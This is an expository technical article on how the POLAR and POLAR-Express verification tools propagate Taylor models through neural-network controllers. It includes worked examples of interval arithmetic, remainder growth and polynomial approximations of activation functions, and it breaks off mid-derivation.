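# Layer-by-layer Taylor-model propagation through neural networks in POLAR and POLAR-Express

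## Reachability of neural-network controlled systems and Taylor models

POLAR and POLAR-Express are research tools that prove properties of physical systems controlled by a neural network, such as that a spacecraft approaching a dock keeps below its speed limit or that a quadrotor ends its flight inside a given region. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan et al., 2022) describes the original tool, and *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2023) describes a faster version. Both tools perform reachability analysis, which computes where a system can go from a whole set of starting states. They use Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The tools carry these models through the network one layer at a time, so that the network's output remains a function of the system's starting state.

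Such proofs are needed because engineers train these controllers, by reinforcement learning or by imitation of another controller, and training gives no guarantee about situations it did not cover. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor generalisation and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the known weaknesses of learned robot controllers. It divides the formal responses into work that brings specifications into training and work that verifies a controller after training. POLAR belongs to the second group.

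### The verification problem

A neural-network controlled system consists of a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process. Its state $x$ is a list of $n$ real numbers, such as positions and velocities, and it changes according to a differential equation $x' = f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the control input. The controller is a feed-forward neural network $\kappa$: data pass through its layers once, from input to output, and the network keeps no memory between runs. At regular intervals of length $\delta_c$ the network reads the state and sets a new $u$, which then stays constant until the next reading. One such interval is a control step. During control step $j$, counting from zero, the system obeys

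$$x'(t) = f(x(t), u_j), \qquad u_j = \kappa(x(j\delta_c)), \qquad j\delta_c \le t \le (j+1)\delta_c.$$

Huang and colleagues assume that $f$ is locally Lipschitz continuous, a mild condition which ensures that exactly one trajectory follows from each state under a constant input. Without noise, the initial state therefore determines the whole trajectory, and the flowmap $\varphi(x_0, t)$ gives the state at time $t$ of the trajectory that began at $x_0$. The flowmap of a nonlinear plant usually has no explicit formula.

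In practice, nobody knows the initial state exactly because sensors and localisation have errors. The designer may also want a guarantee for many starting points. The problem therefore specifies an initial set $X_0$, usually a box, and a number $K$ of control steps. The question is whether every trajectory from $X_0$ avoids an unsafe set for all $K$ steps, or whether every trajectory reaches a target set within $K$ steps.

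One of the test problems in POLAR-Express is a spacecraft docking in a plane, with the dock at the origin. Its horizontal velocity obeys

$$v_x' = 0.002054\,v_y + 3(0.001027)^2 x + f_x/12,$$

where $f_x$ is the horizontal thrust that the network chooses; the vertical equation is similar. The speed limit is $0.2 + 0.002054\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, so it tightens as the craft comes closer. The craft may start at any position with both coordinates between 24 and 26, with both velocity components at $-0.1378$, and the task is to prove that it respects the limit for 120 control steps. Other problems in the same collection concern a target. In one of them a two-dimensional system starts in the box $[0.8, 0.9]\times[0.5, 0.6]$ and has to arrive in $[0, 0.2]\times[0.05, 0.3]$ within 35 steps.

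### Why simulation is no proof and exact answers are unavailable

Simulating such a system from selected initial states takes relatively little computation, and a single bad run is enough to show a problem. However, infinitely many initial states always remain untested, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, sampling can never establish that no trajectory from the initial set ends in a collision. A deliberate search for bad runs is called falsification. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as good at finding bugs but giving weaker guarantees than verification.

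If the number of control steps has no limit, no algorithm can always determine whether a neural-network controlled system reaches a target set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a plant whose new state is simply the control input. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two whole-number counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind halts. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a network that executes one instruction each time it runs. The plant feeds the output back as the next input, so the loop runs the whole program, and the system reaches its target set exactly when the program halts. A network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights suffices, and the initial set can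 be a single point.

This proof does not apply to POLAR's problem, which limits the number of steps. With one initial state and $K$ steps, one can run the loop $K$ times and check the result. A larger initial set would also be manageable in principle, because the plant is so simple and the networks in the proof use the activation function ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) to a finite collection of polyhedra.

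The nonlinear plant rules out exact reachability analysis over a bounded time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes safety over a fixed time span as undecidable for nonlinear plants, whatever the controller. There is also a practical obstacle, which is that no formula for the flowmap is available.

Verification tools therefore compute an overapproximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. In the 2024 journal version of *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues report the outcome of each run as yes, no or unknown, or as "did not finish" if the software fails.

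A yes means the tool has proved the property. The overapproximation avoids the unsafe set or lies wholly inside the target set, so the true reachable set does too. The tool returns no when it has disproved the property, for instance because the whole overapproximation misses the target at the required time, and so every trajectory must miss it. The result is unknown when the overapproximation crosses the boundary of the unsafe or target set, because the part that crosses may contain real trajectories or only approximation error. A tighter computation might then give a definite result. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an older tool, NNV, returned unknown for an adaptive cruise controller whose property POLAR-Express proved.

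A computed reachable set is correct if it contains every state the system can reach, so the set of all states is trivially correct. It is harder to compute sets that stay both correct and tight over $K$ consecutive steps.

### What interval arithmetic loses

The simplest way to compute with sets is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range $[a, b]$ and has a rule for each operation:

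$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\,b-c].$$

The product runs from the smallest to the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Each rule returns an interval containing every possible result, so the final bound is guaranteed even after a long chain of operations.

The bound can be loose, though, when the same variable occurs more than once. If $x$ ranges over $[0,1]$, the rule gives $[-1,1]$ for $x - x$, which is always zero, because it treats the two operands as independent. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. Its effect depends on how a function is written. The true range of $x(1-x)$ is $[0, 0.25]$. Interval arithmetic on the product gives $[0,1]\cdot[0,1]=[0,1]$, while the equivalent form $x - x^2$ gives $[-1,1]$, which is eight times as wide as the true range.

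Smaller intervals give tighter bounds. Splitting $[0,1]$ in half and bounding $x(1-x)$ on each piece shrinks the result from $[0,1]$ to $[0, 0.5]$. But every dimension has to be split, and the largest system in the POLAR experiments, a quadrotor, has 12 state variables. Halving the initial set along each axis gives $2^{12} = 4096$ boxes, each needing its own run.

### Range and function enclosures in a feedback loop

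An interval for the network's output, such as $[-1, 1]$, is a range enclosure. It bounds the control inputs that can occur but does not show which state produces which input. A function enclosure bounds the control input separately for each state $x$, for example to within 0.01 of $-x$.

The difference compounds in a feedback loop. For example, let a one-variable loop have the plant $x' = u$, a control step of 0.5 and the controller $u = -x$, which two ReLU neurons can represent exactly as $\max(0,-x)-\max(0,x)$. Each step halves the state, from $x$ to $x + 0.5u = 0.5x$, so a system that starts anywhere in $[-1,1]$ is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

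With range enclosures, $x$ and $u$ both lie in $[-1,1]$ in the first step, so the new state lies in $[-1,1] + 0.5\cdot[-1,1] = [-1.5, 1.5]$. The enclosure has grown by half, while the true set has shrunk by half. The enclosure is $[-2.25, 2.25]$ after the second step and about $[-57.7, 57.7]$ after the tenth. The loss occurs when the computation combines $x$ with $u$ without the information that $u = -x$. A better range analysis of the network could not fix this, because $[-1,1]$ is already the exact range of $u$ in the first step.

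A function enclosure keeps that information. If every quantity remains an expression in the initial state $x_0$, the first control input is $-x_0$ and the next state is $x_0 - 0.5x_0 = 0.5x_0$. After ten steps, the state is exactly $x_0/1024$.

The toy loop understates how well range methods perform, because modern ones use richer shapes than intervals and some track dependence inside the network. But the same mechanism also appears in real tests. Wang and colleagues paired α,β-CROWN, a strong tool for bounding network outputs, with a solver for the plant, and found that the overapproximation of the closed loop could become large even where the network bounds were fairly tight.

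They also acknowledge the strengths of range methods. One can build such a method from well-engineered existing programs, a solver for the plant and an analyser for the network. Its correctness follows easily from that of the parts, and it often performs well on simple problems. Range methods do worse with strongly nonlinear plants and large initial sets. Function enclosures handle these better but require computing with polynomials in many variables.

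### Taylor models and their arithmetic

A Taylor model is the kind of function enclosure that POLAR uses. It is a pair $(p, I)$ of a polynomial $p$ in variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which range over a box $D$, and an interval $I$, the remainder. The pair is a Taylor model of a function $f$ if

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

The order $k$ is the highest degree that $p$ may have. The polynomial describes how the output depends on the input, and the remainder bounds the polynomial's error. For the exponential function on $[-1,1]$, one Taylor model of order 2 is $\left(1 + x + x^2/2,\ [-0.14, 0.22]\right)$. Adding two more terms of the series gives order 4 and shrinks the remainder to $[-0.01, 0.01]$.

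Wang and colleagues stress that $p$ in a Taylor model can be any polynomial approximation, not just one from a Taylor series, as long as the remainder covers its error. POLAR relies on this for functions that have no Taylor series.

Higher-order Taylor models require more memory and time because a polynomial of order $k$ in $n$ variables can have up to $\binom{n+k}{k}$ terms. At order 4, this limit is 15 terms for two variables and 1820 for the quadrotor's twelve variables.

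To add two Taylor models, one adds the polynomials and adds the remainders:

$$(p_f, I_f) + (p_g, I_g) = (p_f + p_g,\ I_f + I_g).$$

The product takes more care. At any given $x$, write $f = p_f + a$ and $g = p_g + b$, with $a$ somewhere in $I_f$ and $b$ somewhere in $I_g$. Multiplying out gives

$$fg = p_f p_g + a\,p_g + p_f\,b + ab.$$

Only $p_f p_g$ is a polynomial with known coefficients. The other three terms contain the unknown errors, so they have to go into the remainder, and for that one needs an interval bound $B(p)$ on the range of each polynomial. The product $p_f p_g$ may also exceed the order $k$. One then cuts off the part $r_k$ with all terms of degree above $k$ and bounds that as well. The result is the formula that Huang and colleagues give:

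$$\left(p_f p_g - r_k,\ \ I_f\, B(p_g) + B(p_f)\, I_g + I_f I_g + B(r_k)\right).$$

As an example, multiply $(1+x, [-0.1, 0.1])$ by $(x^2, [-0.1, 0.1])$ at order 2, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The polynomials multiply to $x^2 + x^3$. The order allows only $x^2$, so $r_2 = x^3$. On this domain $x^2$ ranges over $[0,1]$, $1+x$ over $[0,2]$ and $x^3$ over $[-1,1]$. The contributions to the remainder are

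| Contribution | Computation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| $I_f\,B(p_g)$ | $[-0.1,0.1]\cdot[0,1]$ | $[-0.1, 0.1]$ |
| $B(p_f)\,I_g$ | $[0,2]\cdot[-0.1,0.1]$ | $[-0.2, 0.2]$ |
| $I_f\,I_g$ | $[-0.1,0.1]\cdot[-0.1,0.1]$ | $[-0.01, 0.01]$ |
| $B(r_2)$ | range of $x^3$ | $[-1, 1]$ |

and the product is $(x^2, [-1.31, 1.31])$. Most of that remainder is the lost cubic term. At order 3 the cubic would stay in the polynomial and the remainder would be $[-0.31, 0.31]$.

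The size of the domain matters just as much. If $x$ ranges only over $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the cubic term is at most 0.001 in size, so truncating it adds almost nothing to the remainder, which is $[-0.122, 0.122]$ at order 2. This is one reason small initial sets are much easier to verify than large ones.

Plain interval arithmetic gives a tighter range for the same product. The two factors range over $[-0.1, 2.1]$ and $[-0.1, 1.1]$, so their product lies in $[-0.21, 2.31]$. The Taylor model covers $[-1.31, 2.31]$ at order 2 and $[-0.31, 2.31]$ at order 3. Its advantage is that it also bounds the product at individual values of $x$. At $x = -1$, the order-3 model confines the product to $[-0.31, 0.31]$, whereas the interval still allows values up to 2.31. Later operations that involve $x$ again can use this tighter bound, and a feedback loop consists of such operations.

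Sums and products are also enough to compose Taylor models, which means substituting one Taylor model into the polynomial of another. Composition is how a Taylor model passes through a network layer. Taylor models can also be integrated, so a solver can use them for differential equations. It can build a flowpipe, which is a Taylor model in the initial state and time that encloses the plant's states over a short time span.

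### Where the method and the two tools come from

Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models in the 1990s for numerical computation with guaranteed error bounds, particularly for differential equations. In 2012, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan extended the approach to systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bouncing ball, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*. Their tool Flow\* (2013) builds flowpipes up to a chosen time and number of jumps, then checks whether they intersect an unsafe set. Xin Chen, its lead developer, later became one of POLAR's authors.

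With the plant's dynamics handled, the remaining problem was the network. Sherlock and ReachNN fitted a polynomial to the whole network, while Verisig 2.0 passed Taylor models through it layer by layer. Huang and colleagues saw two obstacles to the basic layer-by-layer approach. One is that ReLU, among the most common activation functions, has no derivative at zero and hence no Taylor expansion there.

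The other obstacle is that remainders grow quickly. A remainder is still an interval, so it loses dependence like any other interval. In the one-variable loop, if the function enclosure of the controller has a small error, $u = -x + [-0.01, 0.01]$, the polynomial part still halves at each step. The remainder $I$ of the state, however, enters the next state twice, once through $x$ and once through $u$, and interval arithmetic adds the two where they should partly cancel. The remainder therefore grows by half at each step, plus 0.005 for the new error, and after ten steps it is about $[-0.57, 0.57]$. That is a hundred times narrower than the range enclosure but still several hundred times wider than the true range. Inside a network, repeated multiplication by weight matrices adds a related loss, the wrapping effect. Huang and colleagues note that once the remainder is much larger than the polynomial,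 the computation has degraded to interval analysis.

POLAR handles the kink with Bernstein polynomials, which require only that a function be continuous, and the growth with symbolic remainders, which postpone the interval evaluation. Its conference paper appeared in October 2022 at ATVA, a symposium on automated verification. It was written by Chao Huang of the University of Liverpool, Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li of Boston University, Xin Chen of the University of Dayton and Qi Zhu of Northwestern University. A longer preprint, *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), lists four more authors. The same nine people wrote POLAR-Express, which came out as a preprint in April 2023 and in a journal in 2024. The code for both tools is public.

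POLAR-Express adds a tighter and faster treatment of ReLU and spreads the work on each layer over several processor threads. Wang and colleagues state that its single-threaded version is exactly POLAR for a network without ReLU. The tools are harder to distinguish for networks with ReLU, because the long POLAR preprint already contains the tighter ReLU bound that the POLAR-Express papers present as new. The POLAR conference paper has only a general bound that relies on sampling, and the ReLU bound may have been added to the preprint in a revision after 2021.

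## How a Taylor model passes through one layer

POLAR uses a short loop that starts from Taylor models of the network's inputs and works through the network one layer at a time to produce Taylor models of its outputs. POLAR's symbolic remainders and its special treatment of ReLU are refinements of this loop, and Wang and colleagues also present the loop without them.

### The loop

A layer receives a list of numbers $y$ from the layer before it and computes $z = Wy + B$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $B$ is a list of biases, one per neuron. Each neuron then applies its activation function $\sigma$ to its entry of $z$. A network with $M$ hidden layers has $M+1$ layers of this kind, including the output layer.

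The analysis replaces each number in $y$ with a Taylor model. Together these form a pair $(p, I)$, where $p$ is now a list of polynomials and $I$ a list of intervals. The variables in every polynomial are the coordinates of the initial state $x_0$. *Implementation of Taylor Models in CORA 2018* (Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper, 2018) rescales every coordinate to a variable between $-1$ and $1$. In the first control step, this rescaling turns the initial box $[0.8, 0.9]\times[0.5, 0.6]$ from the target problem above into the polynomials $0.85 + 0.05a$ and $0.55 + 0.05b$ with zero remainders. In later control steps, the network's inputs are Taylor models from the plant computation, and their remainders are usually nonzero.

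For each layer, the loop goes through these steps:

1. Apply the weights and biases to the Taylor models. The result $(p_t, I_t) = W(p, I) + B$ encloses the neurons' inputs $z$.
2. For each neuron $j$, compute an interval $[a_j, b_j]$ that contains every value its input can take.
3. On that interval, find a polynomial $p_{\sigma,j}$ in one variable and an error interval $I_{\sigma,j}$ such that $\sigma(z) \in p_{\sigma,j}(z) + I_{\sigma,j}$ for all $z$ in $[a_j, b_j]$.
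4. Substitute the neuron's own Taylor model for $z$, which gives $p_{\sigma,j}(p_{t,j} + I_{t,j}) + I_{\sigma,j}$.
5. Move all terms of degree above $k$ into the remainder.
6. Pass the resulting Taylor models to the next layer as its $(p, I)$.

Correctness follows by induction over layers. Suppose that for every initial state $x_0$ the true value of $y$ lies in $p(x_0) + I$. Then the true $z$ lies in $p_t(x_0) + I_t$, and $[a_j, b_j]$ contains it, so the bound from step 3 applies. The neuron's true output therefore lies in the Taylor model from step 4. Step 5 only enlarges the remainder, so the next layer starts from a correct enclosure.

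Widening a layer increases the number of polynomials but not the number of variables. For a layer with 64 neurons, the method propagates 64 polynomials, all in the $n$ coordinates of the initial state.

### What the affine step preserves

With weights included, the addition rule for Taylor models takes the form that Althoff and colleagues give:

$$\alpha\,(p_1, I_1) + \beta\,(p_2, I_2) = (\alpha p_1 + \beta p_2,\ \alpha I_1 + \beta I_2).$$

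Suppose that a neuron has two inputs with the polynomials $0.5x$ and $0.2x^2$ and the remainders $\pm 0.01$ and $\pm 0.02$, where $x$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$. Its weights are $1$ and $-2$ and its bias is $0.1$. The new polynomial is

$$0.5x - 2(0.2x^2) + 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.5x - 0.4x^2,$$

and the new remainder is $\pm(0.01 + 2\cdot 0.02) = \pm 0.05$. The bias only shifts the constant term.

This step is exact for the polynomials, because a weighted sum of polynomials of order $k$ has order at most $k$ and needs no truncation.

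The remainder of a single neuron is also as tight as the incoming intervals allow. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the two inputs, the new error is $e_1 - 2e_2$. Each error occurs only once in this expression, so interval arithmetic ignores no dependence between terms and gives the exact range. The extreme value $0.05$ is reached at $e_1 = 0.01$ and $e_2 = -0.02$.

The loss appears when a layer has several neurons. Suppose a second neuron reads the same two inputs with weights $1$ and $2$. Its error is $e_1 + 2e_2$, which again ranges over $\pm 0.05$. Because both neurons' errors depend on $e_1$ and $e_2$, the possible pairs of errors form a parallelogram that covers only 32% of the square $[-0.05, 0.05]^2$. Keeping a separate interval for each neuron allows the whole square. If a later affine map adds the two values, $e_2$ cancels and the true error is $2e_1$, or $\pm 0.02$. Interval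 arithmetic gives $\pm 0.1$, which is five times as wide.

As Wang and colleagues describe, a linear map often turns a box into a shape that is not a box, and interval arithmetic has to enclose that shape in a new box. This wrapping effect can affect the remainders at every layer, so POLAR keeps them symbolic. It does not affect the polynomials, because they share the variable $x$ and can cancel.

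### From a neuron's input to its output

Before approximating the activation function, the loop needs an interval for the neuron's input. POLAR-Express gets it by evaluating the Taylor model with interval arithmetic. In the example, $0.5x$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and $-0.4x^2$ in $[-0.4, 0]$, so the input lies in

$$0.1 + [-0.5, 0.5] + [-0.4, 0] + [-0.05, 0.05] = [-0.85, 0.65].$$

The polynomial never exceeds $0.257$ on $[-1, 1]$, so an upper limit of $0.307$ would have been enough. The activation polynomial therefore has to be accurate over an interval about 30% wider than necessary.

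The excess can be far larger. Althoff and colleagues evaluate $0.1x^3 - 0.5x^2 + 1$ for $x$ in $[0, 6]$, where its true range is about $[-0.85, 4.6]$. Plain interval arithmetic gives $[-17, 22.6]$. Rescaling the variable to $[-1, 1]$ first narrows this to $[-4.4, 6.4]$. Their toolbox CORA can also split the domain and bound the polynomial on each piece, which narrows the result to $[-2.15, 5.05]$ after two rounds. Each split takes time, though, and a network needs a bound for every neuron in every control step.

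To continue the example, let the activation be the sigmoid $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Near zero the cubic

$$p_\sigma(z) = 0.5 + 0.25z - z^3/48$$

follows it closely, with an error of at most about $0.0053$ for $z$ in $[-1, 1]$. That interval contains $[-0.85, 0.65]$, so the bound applies here.

Composition replaces $z$ by $0.1 + 0.5x - 0.4x^2 + e$, where $e$ stands for the unknown error in $\pm 0.05$. The cube of a quadratic has degree 6. If the order is 3, the terms in $x^4$, $x^5$ and $x^6$ have to go, and the remaining polynomial is approximately

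$$0.525 + 0.1247x - 0.1013x^2 - 0.0001x^3.$$

The remainder collects error from three places:

| Source of error | Computation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Activation approximation | error bound of the cubic | $[-0.0053, 0.0053]$ |
| Truncation | range of $0.00525x^4 - 0.005x^5 + 0.00133x^6$ | $[-0.0050, 0.0116]$ |
| Inherited remainder | $0.25 \cdot 0.05$ from the linear term, plus $0.0021$ from the cubic term | $[-0.0147, 0.0147]$ |

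The sum is about $[-0.025, 0.032]$. A program that truncates after every multiplication, instead of expanding the cube first, gets nearly the same result.

Raising the order to 6 would remove the truncation error, leaving $\pm 0.02$. A higher order does not reduce the activation error, which depends on the polynomial chosen for $\sigma$. For the sigmoid, even a better polynomial cannot eliminate this error. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give a short argument about a related method, in which polynomials trace out the reachable set as their variables range over a box. Finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe any such set, but not the graph of the sigmoid over an interval, so an exact match is impossible at any degree. For the same reason, the remainder of a Taylor model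 of the sigmoid can become small but never zero.

POLAR's loop can use one kind of polynomial for smooth activations and another for ReLU because the rest of the loop does not depend on how the polynomial and its error bound were found. Xie and Alanwar isolate the activation step in the same way, with a procedure that takes a function and an interval and returns a polynomial and an error bound. They compared two ways of choosing the polynomial, and both produced identical sets in all 280 paired runs on two plants with purely polynomial dynamics, where the procedure has nothing to approximate.

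The inherited remainder differs from the other two errors because every layer rescales it. The activation function multiplies it by roughly the function's slope, which is at most $0.25$ for the sigmoid, so $\pm 0.05$ shrank to $\pm 0.0147$. This bound is slightly too large. The slope of the cubic is $0.25 - z^2/16$, so the true effect cannot exceed $0.0125$, but interval arithmetic adds the magnitudes of the linear and cubic contributions although they have opposite signs.

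The affine step usually enlarges the remainders, because it adds up all the incoming ones, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With 64 inputs and weights of average absolute value $0.2$, equal remainders grow by a factor of $12.8$. A sigmoid layer reduces this factor to about $3.2$, so three such layers in a row multiply an early error by about 33. The slopes of tanh and ReLU can reach 1, so in the worst case those layers do not reduce the factor of $12.8$ at all. These figures assume that all 64 errors have the same sign after weighting, which is unlikely in a real network but can't be ruled out when each remainder is a separate interval.

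### A complete small network

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show what the loop gains over intervals. The hidden neurons are sigmoids with weights $1$ and $-1$ and no biases, and the output adds them:

$$\kappa(x) = s(x) + s(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The output is always exactly 1, because $s(-x) = 1 - s(x)$.

Interval arithmetic correctly computes the range of each neuron, which is about $[0.269, 0.731]$ for both $s(x)$ and $s(-x)$. Adding the two intervals gives $[0.538, 1.462]$, because the intervals alone don't rule out both neurons being at their maximum at once.

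For the Taylor models, the input is $(x, [0, 0])$, and the first affine step produces $(x, [0, 0])$ and $(-x, [0, 0])$. Both neuron inputs range over $[-1, 1]$, so the cubic and its error bound from before serve for both. Composition gives

$$s(x) \in 0.5 + 0.25x - \frac{x^3}{48} \pm 0.0053, \qquad s(-x) \in 0.5 - 0.25x + \frac{x^3}{48} \pm 0.0053.$$

Truncating at order 3 removes no terms, and the input had no remainder. The output layer adds the two models. The terms in $x$ and $x^3$ cancel, leaving $1 \pm 0.011$, which is more than 40 times narrower than the interval result.

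Most of this gain requires only a rough approximation of the sigmoid. The line $0.5 + 0.25z$ stays within $0.019$ of the sigmoid on $[-1, 1]$, so Taylor models of order 1 already give $1 \pm 0.038$. Interval arithmetic corresponds to order 0, as Althoff and colleagues point out, and the large improvement comes from moving to order 1, where the two neurons first share a variable.

The remaining $\pm 0.011$ is entirely an artefact of the remainders. The graphs of the sigmoid and the cubic are both symmetric about the point $(0, 0.5)$, so if the cubic is too low at $x$, it is too high by the same amount at $-x$. The errors of the two neurons are therefore opposites and would cancel in the sum. Replacing each error with an interval loses this relation, so the output layer has to add the widths of the two intervals.

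The example favours Taylor models because the exact output does not depend on $x$ and the polynomials cancel completely. In a trained controller, they usually cancel only partially. The output polynomial then describes how the control input varies with the initial state, and the plant computation can use it in the next stage.

### The cost in monomials

Each neuron has its own polynomial, so the limit of $\binom{n+k}{k}$ monomials applies to each neuron. At order 4, this limit is 210 for the six-variable systems in the POLAR-Express experiments and 1,820 for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's controller has 64 neurons per hidden layer, so one hidden layer can require up to 116,480 coefficients.

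Composing such polynomials is more demanding than storing them, because it multiplies them repeatedly. Multiplying two full polynomials with 1,820 terms each gives about 3.3 million pairs of terms. Only 20,475 of these pairs have a total degree of 4 or less and stay in the polynomial. The program still has to bound the rest and include those bounds in the remainder, but it can bound them in groups.

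These counts are upper limits because a coordinate with a single known starting value contributes no variable. In the docking problem, this applies to both velocity components. Adding layers takes comparatively little extra time. Wang and colleagues state that the running time of the basic loop grows linearly with the number of layers. The neurons' computations within a layer are independent, so a program can run them in parallel.

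Because the number of monomials grows with dimension, others have restricted the polynomials. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute reachable sets on graphics processors for robots that plan while they move. Their experiments go up to 72 dimensions, where a full polynomial of order 4 would have 1,282,975 monomials. They therefore allow only linear terms and, optionally, products of a variable with time, so the Taylor models for all $n$ state variables together need on the order of $n^2$ numbers.

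Shen and Chou bound the network with CROWN, which works backwards from the output and keeps linear bounds, instead of passing Taylor models through it. They judge that linear Taylor models often become too loose in the network, because each layer's approximation ignores what later layers do with it, and that higher-order models often take too much computation. Their concern about computation makes sense for a robot that has to repeat the analysis at every planning step. A proof made once, before deployment, can take longer, and POLAR-Express verified the twelve-variable quadrotor with full layer-by-layer propagation.

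## Approximating smooth activation functions with Taylor and Bernstein polynomials

For a sigmoid or tanh neuron with input range $[a,b]$, POLAR-Express computes two candidate polynomials, each with an error bound. One is a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function's derivatives at one point, and the other is a Bernstein polynomial, which averages the function's values at several points. The better choice depends on the width of the range and the error carried over from earlier layers.

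Tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, since $\tanh(z) = 2s(2z) - 1$, where $s$ is the sigmoid. Approximating tanh on $[-1,1]$ is therefore equivalent to approximating the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$, with all errors doubled.

### The Taylor polynomial and its Lagrange remainder

The Taylor construction expands the activation $\sigma$ around the centre $c = (a+b)/2$ of the range:

$$\sigma(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\sigma^{(i)}(c)}{i!}(z-c)^i \;+\; \frac{\sigma^{(k+1)}(\xi)}{(k+1)!}(z-c)^{k+1}.$$

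The sum is the polynomial. The last term, the Lagrange remainder, is the exact error, but $\xi$ is an unknown point between $c$ and $z$. Replacing $\xi$ with the whole interval $[a,b]$ and evaluating the term with interval arithmetic gives a guaranteed bound.

For the sigmoid on $[-1,1]$, the order-3 Taylor polynomial at $c = 0$ is $0.5 + 0.25z - z^3/48$. The remainder depends on the fourth derivative, whose absolute value never exceeds $0.1277$. Since $(z-c)^4$ is at most 1, the error is at most $0.1277/24 \approx 0.0053$. The actual error is largest at the ends of the interval, where it is about $0.0019$.

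A program may not find the number $0.1277$, though. Streeter and Dillon (2023), in *Sharp Taylor Polynomial Enclosures in One Dimension*, describe the usual procedure, which derives an expression for the derivative and evaluates it with interval arithmetic. They point out that the result depends on how one writes the expression. The sigmoid's fourth derivative is

$$s(1-s)(1-2s)(1-12s+12s^2),$$

where $s$ lies in $[0.269, 0.731]$. Because of the dependency problem, the error bound comes out as $\pm 0.071$. With $t = 2s - 1$, the same derivative becomes $t(1-t^2)(2-3t^2)/4$, and the bound falls to $\pm 0.0096$. The second bound is more than seven times tighter, although the function and the polynomial are the same.

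Even with the exact range of the derivative, the Lagrange bound is loose because it combines the largest derivative anywhere in the range with the largest distance from the centre. Streeter and Dillon put the uncertainty into the highest coefficient of the polynomial instead of its constant term. They show that, as the range shrinks, the tightest such enclosure of degree $k$ is at least $k+1$ times tighter than the one from derivative bounds. For $e^x$ on $[0,2]$, expanded to degree 2 at $0.5$, derivative bounds put the top coefficient in $[0.5, 3.6945]$, while the tightest interval is $[0.70255, 1.4522]$.

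This gain does not carry over to Taylor models in general. If the derivative in the remainder is nonzero at the centre, its term dominates the error on a small range, and both methods have to cover it. The sigmoid centred at zero is an exception because its fourth derivative is zero there, so the Lagrange bound on the cubic Taylor polynomial's error approaches five times the true error as the range shrinks. Streeter and Dillon suggest that their enclosures could produce tighter Taylor models but leave that to future work.

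### The Bernstein polynomial

The order-$k$ Bernstein polynomial of $\sigma$ on $[a,b]$ uses the function's values at $k+1$ evenly spaced points, including both ends:

$$p(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \sigma\!\left(a + \tfrac{i}{k}(b-a)\right) \binom{k}{i}\, t^i (1-t)^{k-i}, \qquad t = \frac{z-a}{b-a}.$$

The factors after $\sigma(\cdot)$ are the probabilities of getting $i$ heads in $k$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $t$. They are nonnegative and sum to 1, so $p(z)$ is a weighted average of the sampled values. The weights are largest for sample points near $z$. At each end of the interval, a single weight equals 1, so $p$ agrees with $\sigma$. At the sample points in between, $p$ generally differs from $\sigma$, so it is not an interpolating polynomial.

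For the sigmoid on $[-1,1]$ at order 3, the sample points are $-1$, $-1/3$, $1/3$ and $1$, and the polynomial is approximately

$$0.5 + 0.2352z - 0.0042z^3.$$

It is flatter at the centre than the Taylor cubic and bends less. Its largest error is about $0.0055$, near $z = \pm 0.56$.

The formula contains no derivatives, so it also works for a function with a kink. As the order rises, the fraction of heads concentrates around $t$, and the weights concentrate on sample points close to $z$. If $\sigma$ is continuous, its values at those points are close to $\sigma(z)$, so the polynomial converges to the function over the whole interval. The argument fails at a jump, where nearby points can have very different values.

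The same reasoning gives a first error bound. Suppose $\sigma$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that its value changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input. The typical distance between $z$ and the randomly chosen sample point is at most $(b-a)/(2\sqrt{k})$, so the error is at most

$$\frac{L(b-a)}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) use the multivariate version of this bound for a polynomial that approximates an entire network, but they describe such bounds as often over-conservative. For the sigmoid on $[-1,1]$ at order 3, where $L = 1/4$, the bound is $0.144$, about 26 times the true error.

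### Bounding the error by sampling

ReachNN also introduced a tighter bound based on measuring the error at many points, and POLAR uses it for single neurons. The method divides $[a,b]$ into $m$ equal segments and computes the gap $|p(c_i) - \sigma(c_i)|$ at the midpoint $c_i$ of each one. It then takes the largest gap and adds an allowance for the points in between:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{i=1,\dots,m} |p(c_i) - \sigma(c_i)| + L\,\frac{b-a}{m}.$$

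To see why this bound holds, take any $z$ in the range and let $c_i$ be the midpoint of its segment. By the triangle inequality,

$$|p(z)-\sigma(z)| \le |p(z)-p(c_i)| + |p(c_i)-\sigma(c_i)| + |\sigma(c_i)-\sigma(z)|.$$

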